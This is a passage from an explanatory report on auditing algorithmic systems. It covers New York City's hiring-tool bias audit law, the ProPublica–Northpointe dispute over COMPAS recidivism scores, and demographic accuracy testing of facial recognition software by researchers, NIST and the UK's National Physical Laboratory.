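An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer owed one, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". They therefore don't conclude that most employers were breaking the law, and they list seven possible explanations. The employer may not use such a tool, may not have heard of the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit that it decided not to publish. It may have sent its notices by email or post, or put the documents somewhere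 hard to find. Some of these would be violations and some wouldn't, but they look much the same from outside. As a result, researchers can count the employers that comply openly but can't calculate a rate of non-compliance.

The penalties may give employers little reason to publish. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but they assume one violation a day, and an employer that failed to notify thousands of candidates could perhaps owe much more. Publishing a disparity could help a regulator or a rejected applicant bring a discrimination case, which might cost the employer more than the penalties. No federal agency had promised to protect employers that publish. The risk from federal regulators has probably shrunk since they began to abandon the Uniform Guidelines in 2026, but the local law explicitly preserves applicants' right to sue.

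This may also have affected which results became public. Nearly all the impact ratios the students found were above 0.8. Those ratios may be typical of the tools employers use, but employers with worse results could also have kept them private, or given the tool less weight in their decisions so that the law no longer applied.

### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later assembled a larger collection for *Auditing the Audits*. They spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit posted between July 2023 and early November 2024, and found 44 reports from 31 organisations. Many reports covered several tools or positions, so the team counted 116 audits in all. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a critic of the law, but the team has published its data and code.

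Of the 116 audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The earlier study's figure, 96% above 0.8, counts individual ratios rather than audits. If each of the 23 ratios in a full audit had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, more than half of such audits would have at least one that did. So a single low ratio isn't strong evidence against a tool, especially when the group is small. None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women overall. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group was selected at less than four-fifths of the rate of a white group. The other sets followed no clear pattern.

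An impact ratio shouldn't exceed 1, but 54% of audits had at least one that did, mostly because the auditor had combined results in a way that didn't use the most selected group as the point of comparison. In other audits, the selection rate didn't match the numbers of applicants and selections printed in the same table.

Gerchick and colleagues also found identical figures in audits posted by different employers. JetBlue, Citizens Bank, Pfizer and the retailer Burlington, for example, had posted audits of HireVue's interview and assessment tools that shared some figures. DCI Consulting Group had conducted every audit in which the researchers found duplicates. The researchers couldn't establish the cause in each case, but pooling data from several employers, which the rule permits, would explain the matches. An applicant to Burlington who reads such an audit can't tell how much of it, if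 any, describes Burlington's own hiring.

Test data were less common, used in 16% of reports, but some were worthless as evidence. In some audits, the applicants' scores came from Python's `random.uniform` function, which generates random numbers. About half of every group will then score above the median, and with enough imaginary applicants every impact ratio will be close to 1, however biased the tool is. Another set of test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group.

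Some auditors and vendors made strong claims despite such weaknesses. One dashboard, for an audit that used only test data, coloured every result green for "clear". A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version apparently didn't give the number of applicants in each group. Another auditor announced that tools had "passed", including some for which it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

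Comparing results over time was hard too. The researchers found follow-up reports from 2024 for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers and auditors posted the new audit at the same web address as the previous one, which erased it. In 86% of audits, the researchers couldn't find the date when the employer began using the tool, although the law requires employers to publish it. In 62%, they couldn't tell which job the tool was for, information the law doesn't require.

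### How much missing data could matter

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several, these applicants were the majority. Applicants don't have to give this information, and some employers don't ask for it. DCWP doesn't let auditors infer it, for instance with software.

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far the missing applicants could shift each ratio. Suppose a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and another *x* applicants gave no answer. If all *x* belonged to the group, its true selection rate would lie between two extremes, depending on whether the tool rejected or selected all of them:

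$$\frac{s}{n+x} \;\le\; \text{selection rate} \;\le\; \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

Dividing both ends by the selection rate of the most selected group gives the bounds on the impact ratio.

Suppose a tool selects 100 of an employer's 200 white applicants and 45 of its 100 Black applicants. The selection rates are 50% and 45%, so the audit reports an impact ratio of 0.90. Another 60 applicants didn't state their race. The table shows how much the ratio could change under different assumptions about them, with the white selection rate held at 50%.

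| Assumption about the 60 applicants | Lowest selection rate for Black applicants | Highest | Range of the impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All could be Black | 45/160 = 28% | 105/160 = 66% | 0.56 to 1.31 |
| A third are Black, as among the known applicants | 45/120 = 38% | 65/120 = 54% | 0.75 to 1.08 |
| Any could be Black, but the tool is known to have selected 27 of the 60 | 45/133 = 34% | 72/127 = 57% | 0.68 to 1.13 |

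A range that extends above 1 means Black applicants may really have been the most selected group. In this example, only 13 missing applicants, all Black and all rejected, would be enough to bring the ratio below 0.8.

When the researchers assumed that all the missing applicants could belong to one group, 70% of the impact ratios they examined could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28%. They think the second assumption is unlikely to hold in practice, and they may be right, but the first is even less likely. Both figures are worst cases, not estimates of how many tools are biased. They mainly help a buyer judge how much confidence to place in a reported ratio.

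The improvement in the last row of the table would take little work. The tool has already processed the applicants who gave no answer, so the vendor or employer should know how many of them it selected. The law currently requires only a count of these applicants. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors also publish the number selected, which they could do without asking anyone's race.

### What employers and auditors say

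The law requires the employer to have the tool audited, although the vendor usually built it and may hold much of the data. Wright and colleagues suggest this is because a city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere. An employer that wants to comply may therefore depend on a vendor that the law doesn't require to help. The employer's auditor typically can't inspect how the tool works.

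Auditors told Groves and colleagues, in interviews that Gerchick and colleagues cite, that they had serious trouble getting the data they felt they needed. They also worried that the law leaves so much open to interpretation that a dishonest company could choose whichever data made it look best. The rule doesn't entitle auditors to any particular access. In DCWP's own example, the vendor collects results from several employers and gives them to the auditor, who calculates the ratios. An auditor can do that correctly without seeing the tool or being able to tell whether the vendor left out some applicants.

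One commenter on the draft rule argued that AI auditing was becoming an industry with its own economic interests, that auditors would be tempted to favour large clients, and that the city should regulate them as governments regulate financial auditors. DCWP tightened its definition of auditor independence during the drafting, but did not add licensing or inspection of auditors.

Employers objected to having to wait ten business days before using their software. The hospital group NYU Langone told DCWP that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a year, and that the wait would prolong staff shortages. DCWP's later guidance mostly solves this problem by letting an employer post one general notice on its website and, ten business days later, use the tool for any job, including jobs it advertises afterwards.

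A broader objection is that the law covers software but not the people it replaces. Another commenter described recruiters who glance at a CV for ten seconds and decide on instinct, leaving no record to audit. The objection seems fair. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that no law makes employers disclose bias among human reviewers, so an applicant who reads that a tool has an impact ratio of 0.85 can't know whether a human would do better or worse. This is a reason to measure human decisions too, but it doesn't make a poor audit of the software more informative.

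### Enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits government bodies, published a review that called DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DCWP mostly waited for complaints and received very few, possibly because complaints weren't getting through. The comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline by calling about hiring tools, and DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

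DCWP had also checked 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential breaches of requirements on matters such as the auditor's independence, the data, and where the company posted its results. One company may account for several of these, and nobody has proved any of them, so the findings don't show that 17 of the 32 companies, or 53%, broke the law. The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits, compiled by the ACLU and by researchers at Cornell, so the checks could not show how many employers should have published one and didn't.

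Timko and Schmidt write for the blog of DCI, the firm whose audits contained the duplicated results, and DLA Piper advises employers on compliance. Both firms stand to gain if clients expect stricter enforcement. But their accounts agree on the main findings, and the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), written by two lawyers at another firm, describes the same weaknesses.

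DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better, review published audits more closely, and make more use of the city's technology office, whose experts it had seldom consulted. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the comptroller had identified.

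The comptroller concluded that DCWP may investigate proactively but rarely does. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives DCWP no power to do so. The comptroller's view seems more accurate, because the statute lets the city go to court to correct violations, and DCWP's commissioner can issue subpoenas, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026).

The department has changed considerably since the period the comptroller reviewed. Its commissioner in 2026 is Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that in the autumn he set out a strategy for AI that emphasises enforcing existing laws. In November, the law firm WilmerHale wrote that the department had more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division,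 and that its early priorities included pricing, subscriptions and algorithmic decision-making. The firm advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them.

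## COMPAS: an audit of a recidivism tool from public records

New York City relies on employers to publish the results of their own bias audits. In Florida, journalists could request the scores from another black-box tool, COMPAS, because the buyer was a county sheriff's office and the state has strong open-records laws. COMPAS predicts whether defendants will reoffend. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an article for the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants. The vendor responded with other figures from the same data that seemed to show the tool was fair.

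### What COMPAS scores

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Its vendor, Northpointe, now trades as equivant. Staff complete a 137-item questionnaire using the defendant's criminal record and an interview. Some items cover past arrests, and others cover friends who take illegal drugs or parents who have been to prison. The software produces separate scores for different risks, including the risk of any new offence and the risk of a violent one. Scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Each score ranks the defendant against a comparison group, so an 8 doesn't mean an 80% chance of reoffending.

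COMPAS is one of the most widely used tools of its kind in the United States, according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, a paper on another risk tool. Northpointe designed it to help corrections staff plan supervision and treatment, but courts have also used it for other purposes. At the time of the audit, Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Judges in Wisconsin see the scores in a report they receive before sentencing.

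### ProPublica's audit

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes an adversarial audit. The reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people Broward County scored in 2013 and 2014 through a records request, and kept the 11,757 scored before trial. They then downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website, collected jail and prison records, and matched everything by name and date of birth. When they checked 400 random cases, they found errors in 3.75%.

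ProPublica counted people as reoffending if police booked them into jail for a new offence within two years. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date didn't count. The two-year period came from Northpointe's user guide. ProPublica also grouped medium and high scores together as "higher risk" because, according to the guide, supervision agencies are more interested in both than in low scores. The resulting sample had 7,214 people, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 were white.

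| Group and outcome | Low score | Medium or high score |
|---|---|---|
| Black, no new arrest | 990 | 805 |
| Black, new arrest | 532 | 1,369 |
| White, no new arrest | 1,139 | 349 |
| White, new arrest | 461 | 505 |

ProPublica compared defendants who had the same outcome and found that both error rates favored white defendants. Of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, 805 had a medium or high score, a false positive rate of 45%. The rate for white defendants was 23%. Among defendants who were arrested again, the tool gave a low score to 28% of the Black defendants and 48% of the white defendants.

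Angwin and colleagues also called the score "remarkably unreliable" at predicting violent crime, because only 20% of the people it flagged were later arrested for it. That rate was still higher than the 11% in the whole sample and the 8% among people with low violence scores, so a flag had some predictive value.

### Northpointe's reply

The main argument of Northpointe's 37-page critique amounts to reading the same table down the columns. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. This share is the positive predictive value (PPV). If it is about equal for both groups, a judge who sees a higher score can draw roughly the same conclusion about a defendant of either race. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, confirmed that COMPAS met this standard in the Broward data at ProPublica's cut-off and at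 every higher one.

The company also objected that grouping medium scores with high ones inflated the false positives. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* replied that counting only high scores made the disparity starker, with false positive rates of 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

They also wrongly replied that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with a higher score. By their own figures, 59% of higher-scoring white defendants reoffended, compared with 63% of higher-scoring Black defendants. They had relied on the likelihood ratio, which measures how much a higher score raises the odds of reoffending above the average for that person's group. The ratio was larger for white defendants, who started from lower odds.

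Northpointe also found that four of the 10,985 people in one analysis had overlapping time periods. ProPublica acknowledged the error but said that removing those people changed nothing. Both sides missed a much larger error, which Barenstein (2019) reported three years later in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*. The arrest records ended on April 1, 2016, so nobody scored after April 1, 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica correctly dropped the people without full follow-up who had no new arrest, but kept 998 who had one.

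| | Black, as published | Black, corrected | White, as published | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |
| PPV | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

The false positive rates didn't change, because they depend only on people who didn't reoffend. The false negative rates hardly moved, because the extra 998 people had much the same mix of scores as the other reoffenders. ProPublica's central finding still held. The correction worsened PPV, Northpointe's preferred measure, by more. Barely half of the people with higher scores had reoffended, and the gap in PPV between the groups grew from about four points to six. Barenstein could find the error because ProPublica had published its data and code. Northpointe had an obvious motive to look for mistakes in the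 same files, but it had used the faulty data in its own rebuttal.

### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed that the two measures of fairness conflict whenever one group reoffends more often than the other. Four quantities are linked by an identity:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

FPR is the false positive rate, and FNR is the false negative rate. PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and *p*, the base rate, is the share of the whole group who reoffend.

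The identity follows from counting people. In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the tool correctly flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the number of correct flags by this ratio gives the number of people wrongly flagged, and dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate.

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35 in each of two groups of 1,200 people, with base rates of 50% and 40%.

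| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 600 | 480 |
| Correctly flagged | 390 | 312 |
| Wrongly flagged | 260 | 208 |
| PPV | 390/650 = 60% | 312/520 = 60% |
| Do not reoffend | 600 | 720 |
| False positive rate | 260/600 = 43% | 208/720 = 29% |

Flagged people reoffend at the same rate in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet among people who will never reoffend, those in group A are about one and a half times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. This can happen even if the model doesn't use race and nobody makes a mistake.

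The vendor could bring group A's false positive rate down to 29% only by missing more of the group's reoffenders or by raising its PPV. If the PPV stayed at 60%, the tool would have to miss 57% of group A's reoffenders instead of 35%. If it still missed 35%, the PPV in group A would have to rise to 69%, so a flag would mean a higher risk for group A than for group B. Chouldechova calculated that equalising the false positive rates in the Broward data at the same PPV would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders. She thinks it may sometimes be better to accept unequal PPVs, for instance by setting a different cut-off for each group, although using race directly would raise legal problems. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or if a flag is never wrong.

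This explains why some gap in the error rates was unavoidable once the PPVs were equal, but the gap can still do harm. Chouldechova points out that if a high score leads to a harsher penalty, people in the group with the higher base rate will on average get harsher penalties, including those who would not have reoffended. But if a high score leads to help, such as drug treatment, a false positive may do little damage. The choice of measure therefore depends on how the buyer uses the score, which the vendor may not know.

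Nobody can check a claim that a risk tool is "fair" until the buyer and vendor agree on a measure, the groups to compare, the cut-off score and the outcome. For example, a county could use its own files to test the claim that false positive rates for Black and white defendants differ by less than five percentage points, where a score of 5 or above counts as high risk and a new arrest within two years counts as reoffending.

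Even then, the test would measure arrests, not crimes. Police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, according to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites. If police are more likely to catch offenders from one group than another, that distorts the base rates and every other measure in the identity. Neither ProPublica nor Northpointe could correct for this.

### Untrained people and a two-feature model

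A buyer might also ask whether COMPAS is accurate enough to be worth paying for. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared its predictions with those of 400 people recruited online. Each person read 50 short descriptions of real Broward defendants, which included their sex, age, current charge and earlier offences, and guessed who would reoffend within two years. They were right 62% of the time on average, against 65% for COMPAS. A simple formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS.

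The vendor, equivant, replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the researchers were wrong to describe COMPAS as using 137 inputs. It said most of the questions identify a person's needs and play no part in the risk scores. This seems true, since the vendor's documentation links at most 40 items to the two main reoffending scores. But it doesn't affect the comparison, because two inputs are still far fewer than the tool uses. The company also objected that the researchers hadn't tested their model on a separate population, which is a fairer criticism.

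*A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, published in the federal courts' probation journal, drew the opposite conclusion from the same experiment. It argued that the algorithm beat individual people and tied only with the pooled answers of groups of 20. Judges usually decide alone, so the comparison with individuals is more relevant to a court, but the algorithm's advantage over individuals was only about three percentage points.

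Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and extended it to 645 participants and three more sets of cases. On the original cases they got nearly the same result, with 64% accuracy for people and 65% for COMPAS. They suspected that the design had helped the participants, who saw only a few relevant facts and learned after each guess whether they were right. Judges rarely get such feedback. For violent crime, which was much rarer, people were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, the same score a tool would have got by predicting no violence by anyone.

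A better test is whether the people judged riskiest actually reoffend. Lin and colleagues tried this with a rival commercial tool, the LSI-R, using more detailed case descriptions. In one state, the half of defendants whom participants judged riskiest included 58% of the reoffenders, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The half ranked riskiest by the LSI-R included 74%, and the half ranked riskiest by the researchers' own statistical model included 80%.

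These results are good evidence for using statistics, but weaker evidence for buying a secret product. On the original Broward cases, a model that Lin and colleagues fitted to the five facts in the descriptions was right 68% of the time, three percentage points better than COMPAS. In Barenstein's corrected data, COMPAS is right about 66% of the time, only slightly more often than a tool that rated everybody low risk, which would be right 64% of the time.

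### The secret formula in court

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned these ratings, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when refusing him probation. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

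Loomis appealed, arguing that he couldn't challenge the accuracy of a score whose formula Northpointe kept as a trade secret. His expert witness testified that the judge didn't even know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin or another state.

Wisconsin's supreme court rejected Loomis's appeal in July 2016. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016), in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, reasoned that Loomis could at least check the 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, and could argue that other evidence contradicted the score. But a defendant who finds that all 21 answers are correct still doesn't know how much weight each one had, or whether the program combined them properly.

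The secrecy was a problem for the judges too. Loomis's lawyers believed that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the state believed that it only compared men with other men. The court didn't establish which account was right, but ruled that using gender made the scores more accurate. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works and that "few answers were available". Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the court refused it over her objection.

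The ruling restricts how judges may use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live under supervision. Judges must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report that contains a COMPAS score must also warn them that:

- the vendor has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it calculates the scores;
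- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin;
- its makers intended it for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

ProPublica had published its audit seven weeks earlier, and Bradley cited it as one source of the concern about race. She added that the court could not judge the science on either side. The trial judge had said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, so the court didn't have to decide what should happen when a score changes the sentence.

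The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, as SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* records. The vendor, equivant, announced the Wisconsin decision in *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* under the heading "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing". The text quotes the condition that courts observe the "limitations and cautions". But another state's corrections department could easily read the heading as an endorsement of the product, when the Wisconsin court had ruled only on whether using it was constitutional.

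### An attempt to reconstruct the score

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to work out part of the formula from outside. Northpointe's documentation describes the violence score as a weighted sum but doesn't give the weights:

$$\text{score} = -w_1(\text{age}) - w_2(\text{age at first arrest}) + w_3(\text{violence}) + w_4(\text{education and work}) + w_5(\text{noncompliance})$$

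The last three terms are subscales built from the questionnaire. For someone arrested for the first time, with nothing else counting against them, these subscales should be zero and the two ages should be the same. The score then depends on age alone, and nobody of that age should score lower. If the documentation is right, the lowest score at each age should fall on a straight line.

Rudin and colleagues plotted the scores against age and found a curve. They estimated that each extra year of age lowered the violence score about eight times as much before age 22 as after 48. They concluded that the documentation was probably wrong about how the tool treats age.

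The researchers couldn't be sure, because they had none of the answers used to compute the education and work subscale, or the substance abuse subscale in the general score. They had to assume that for most ages their data included someone with the lowest possible risk on every subscale, which only Northpointe can confirm. Two Northpointe employees disputed the paper, and the researchers replied in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020).

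The shape of the curve matters for another of ProPublica's claims about race. Its reporters calculated that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after allowing for age, sex, criminal record and later reoffending. Rudin and colleagues argue that this calculation wrongly assumed a straight-line effect of age, and that once they subtract their curve, the scores don't necessarily depend on race. Their description is slightly off, because ProPublica had sorted people into three age bands. But the middle band treats everyone from 25 to 45 as alike, so the objection still has force. Rudin and colleagues also found that a model using only age would look as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

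The researchers also found a number of defendants with long criminal records and low scores. Someone may have entered the wrong record, the software may have miscalculated, or questionnaire answers that the researchers couldn't see may have justified the score. If the formula were published, a defence lawyer could recalculate a score by hand to find out.

### The agencies' own tests

An agency can test how well COMPAS predicts arrests without knowing the formula. It already has the scores and can get the arrest records more easily than a newsroom can. Several agencies have run such tests, though not always before they began using the tool.

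A 2007 report to California's corrections department found "no sound evidence" that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's inmates, and could not recommend using the tool on individuals. The department's final validation study in 2010 called COMPAS reliable, though not perfect. The general score reached the conventional standard of 0.70 on a measure of how often a tool ranks a reoffender above someone who doesn't reoffend, where random guessing would get 0.50. The violence score fell short of the standard. New York's criminal justice agency tested the tool on people on probation and reported in 2012 that its accuracy was satisfactory, at 71%.

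ProPublica's result for Broward County was somewhat lower than the 0.68 in Northpointe's own study. On a similar measure, the general score reached 0.66 with all ten levels and 0.64 with only low, medium and high. Differences between the populations might explain gaps this small, which is a reason for each agency to do its own test.

Wisconsin adopted COMPAS statewide in 2012 and still hadn't completed a validation study on its own population when the court ruled four years later. This was not unusual for risk tools. A 2013 review of 19 of them, by Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh, found that most had been through only one or two American validation studies, often by the tool's developers. Desmarais told ProPublica that she could find no substantial body of American research on whether the scores were racially biased.

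All these results come from people scored more than a decade ago. The Wisconsin court warned that agencies must keep retesting such tools as populations change, so an agency that relies on COMPAS in 2026 needs recent figures on its own defendants, including error rates by race.

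## Facial recognition: research audits and government testing

ProPublica couldn't run COMPAS and had to use scores that a county had already produced. Facial analysis software is easier to test from outside because several vendors sell it as an online service that returns an answer for any photo a customer sends. The harder parts are finding photos that represent the people it will be used on and judging whether the results apply to a buyer's own cameras.

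The software does several jobs. Classification estimates a trait, such as sex, from a single photo. Verification compares two photos to check whether they show the same person, as when a phone unlocks. Identification searches a database or watchlist for the person in a photo, and a mistake there can lead the police to the wrong suspect.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) was an adversarial audit of facial classification. In April and May 2017, the researchers sent photos to services sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, and recorded whether each service labelled the person male or female. They relied on these test queries alone. Gebru worked for Microsoft's research arm, and Microsoft's product did best, but the researchers released their photos so that others could repeat the test.

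Existing test sets contained too few people with darker skin. In one US government benchmark, about 80% of the people had lighter skin, and 4.4% were women with darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru instead collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, which all have many women in parliament. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the three darkest types as darker. The table shows the share of each group that the services mislabelled.

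| Service | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A vendor could truthfully have advertised overall accuracy of 88% to 94%. But overall error is an average that depends on who is in the test:

$$\text{overall error} = \sum_{g} (\text{share of the test in group } g) \times (\text{error rate in group } g)$$

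Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the parliamentarians in the test, so their 20.8% error rate contributed 4.4 percentage points (0.213 × 20.8%) of Microsoft's 6.3% overall error. If the test had contained the same mix of people as the government benchmark, Microsoft's overall error would have been about 2.2% and IBM's about 5.1%, even with the same error rates for darker-skinned women and every other group.

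Picture quality doesn't seem to explain the gap. The African portraits tended to be of lower quality than the European ones, so the researchers looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were sharp and consistent and showed people with a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's service labelled every man and every lighter woman there correctly, but mislabelled 24% of the darker women. Skin colour may not be the direct cause either. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that the training data may have lacked certain face shapes or styles of dress and hair.

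### The follow-up and Amazon's objections

All three companies updated their software within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, then repeated the test and found that error had fallen by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points overall and by 17.7 to 30.4 points for darker women. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. Amazon's software mislabelled 8.7% of people overall and 31.4% of darker women, and Kairos's mislabelled 6.6% and 22.5%.

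The contrast suggests, but doesn't prove, that public criticism pushed the named companies to improve. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos on these photos before, so they may have been improving too. The photos were also public by the second test, so the companies could have tuned their software to them, though there is no evidence that any did.

Amazon objected that gender classification and identification are different technologies, so errors in one aren't evidence of errors in the other. It also said that it advised police to accept only matches with a confidence score of at least 99%, and that the researchers had tested an outdated version. The researchers replied that they had tested the product as it was sold to customers, and that a recommended threshold doesn't protect people if customers can ignore it. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, an Amazon customer, said at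 the time that it didn't use a threshold.

Amazon was right that the audit had not measured how often its software would match a face to the wrong person, which required a separate test. But Amazon was also selling gender classification, and the audit was good evidence about that. The 99% threshold was irrelevant to the gender results because it applies to matches between faces.

### Sealed tests at NIST

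The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has tested facial recognition software for many years. Vendors send it working software, which NIST runs on its own computers without needing the source code. The test photos include police mugshots and visa pictures that vendors never see, so they can't train their software on those photos or adjust its answers to them. NIST publishes the results under each vendor's name, which lets buyers compare competing products on the same test without paying for it. The Federal Trade Commission drew on NIST's results in its case against the vendor IntelliVision.

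The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score, and the threshold is the score needed to count as a match. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) distinguishes investigation, which uses no threshold, from identification, which uses one. Without a threshold, the software always returns a list of the most similar faces for a person to examine, even if the right face isn't in the database. For tests with a threshold, NIST sets it so that at most three of every 1,000 searches produce false matches, then measures how often the software misses the right person, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*.

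In December 2019 NIST published a study of demographic differences that covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers, using 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. False positive rates differed between some groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, depending on the algorithm. They were generally highest for people from East Asia, West Africa and East Africa, and lowest for Eastern Europeans, although several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces. False negative rates differed much less. Some identification algorithms had no detectable gap in false positives, so a buyer needs figures for the specific product it is considering.

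Test results for a vendor may cover different software from what the buyer uses. British police search their national database with software from the German company Cognitec. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that NIST's tests show clear improvement between the company's 2018 and 2024 submissions, including for older West African women, the group with the most false matches. The police were using version 5.5 when Cognitec had reached 5.9. Participation in NIST's tests is also voluntary, and Amazon was not among the developers in the 2019 study.

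### How a threshold changed the results for British police

The Home Office, which buys the national database's software for police forces, commissioned its own test from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute. NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes testing version 5.5 of the software on photos of 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and teenage police cadets. NPL added a portrait of each volunteer to about 180,000 police custody photos, then searched for the volunteers using other photos of them. It also ran searches with the volunteer's portrait removed, so that any match would be wrong.

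Without a threshold, the top result was correct in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. But a search for someone who wasn't in the database would have returned up to 200 strangers. The next table shows NPL's results with a threshold. The last five columns give the share of searches for an absent person that returned at least one wrong match.

| Threshold | Right person found | Everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
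|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The same software looks fair at 0.90 but badly biased at 0.80. Even at 0.90, it found 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of white volunteers and 87% of Black volunteers. In this kind of search, though, a miss mostly means the police lose a lead, while a wrong match can bring an innocent person in the database under suspicion.

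Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women at some settings. At a setting of 0.80, the rates were 9.9% and 0.1%. The gap is much too large to be chance, but the exact ratio is unreliable because the test included only 82 white women, with about ten searches for each, so a rate of 0.1% probably means a single wrong match.

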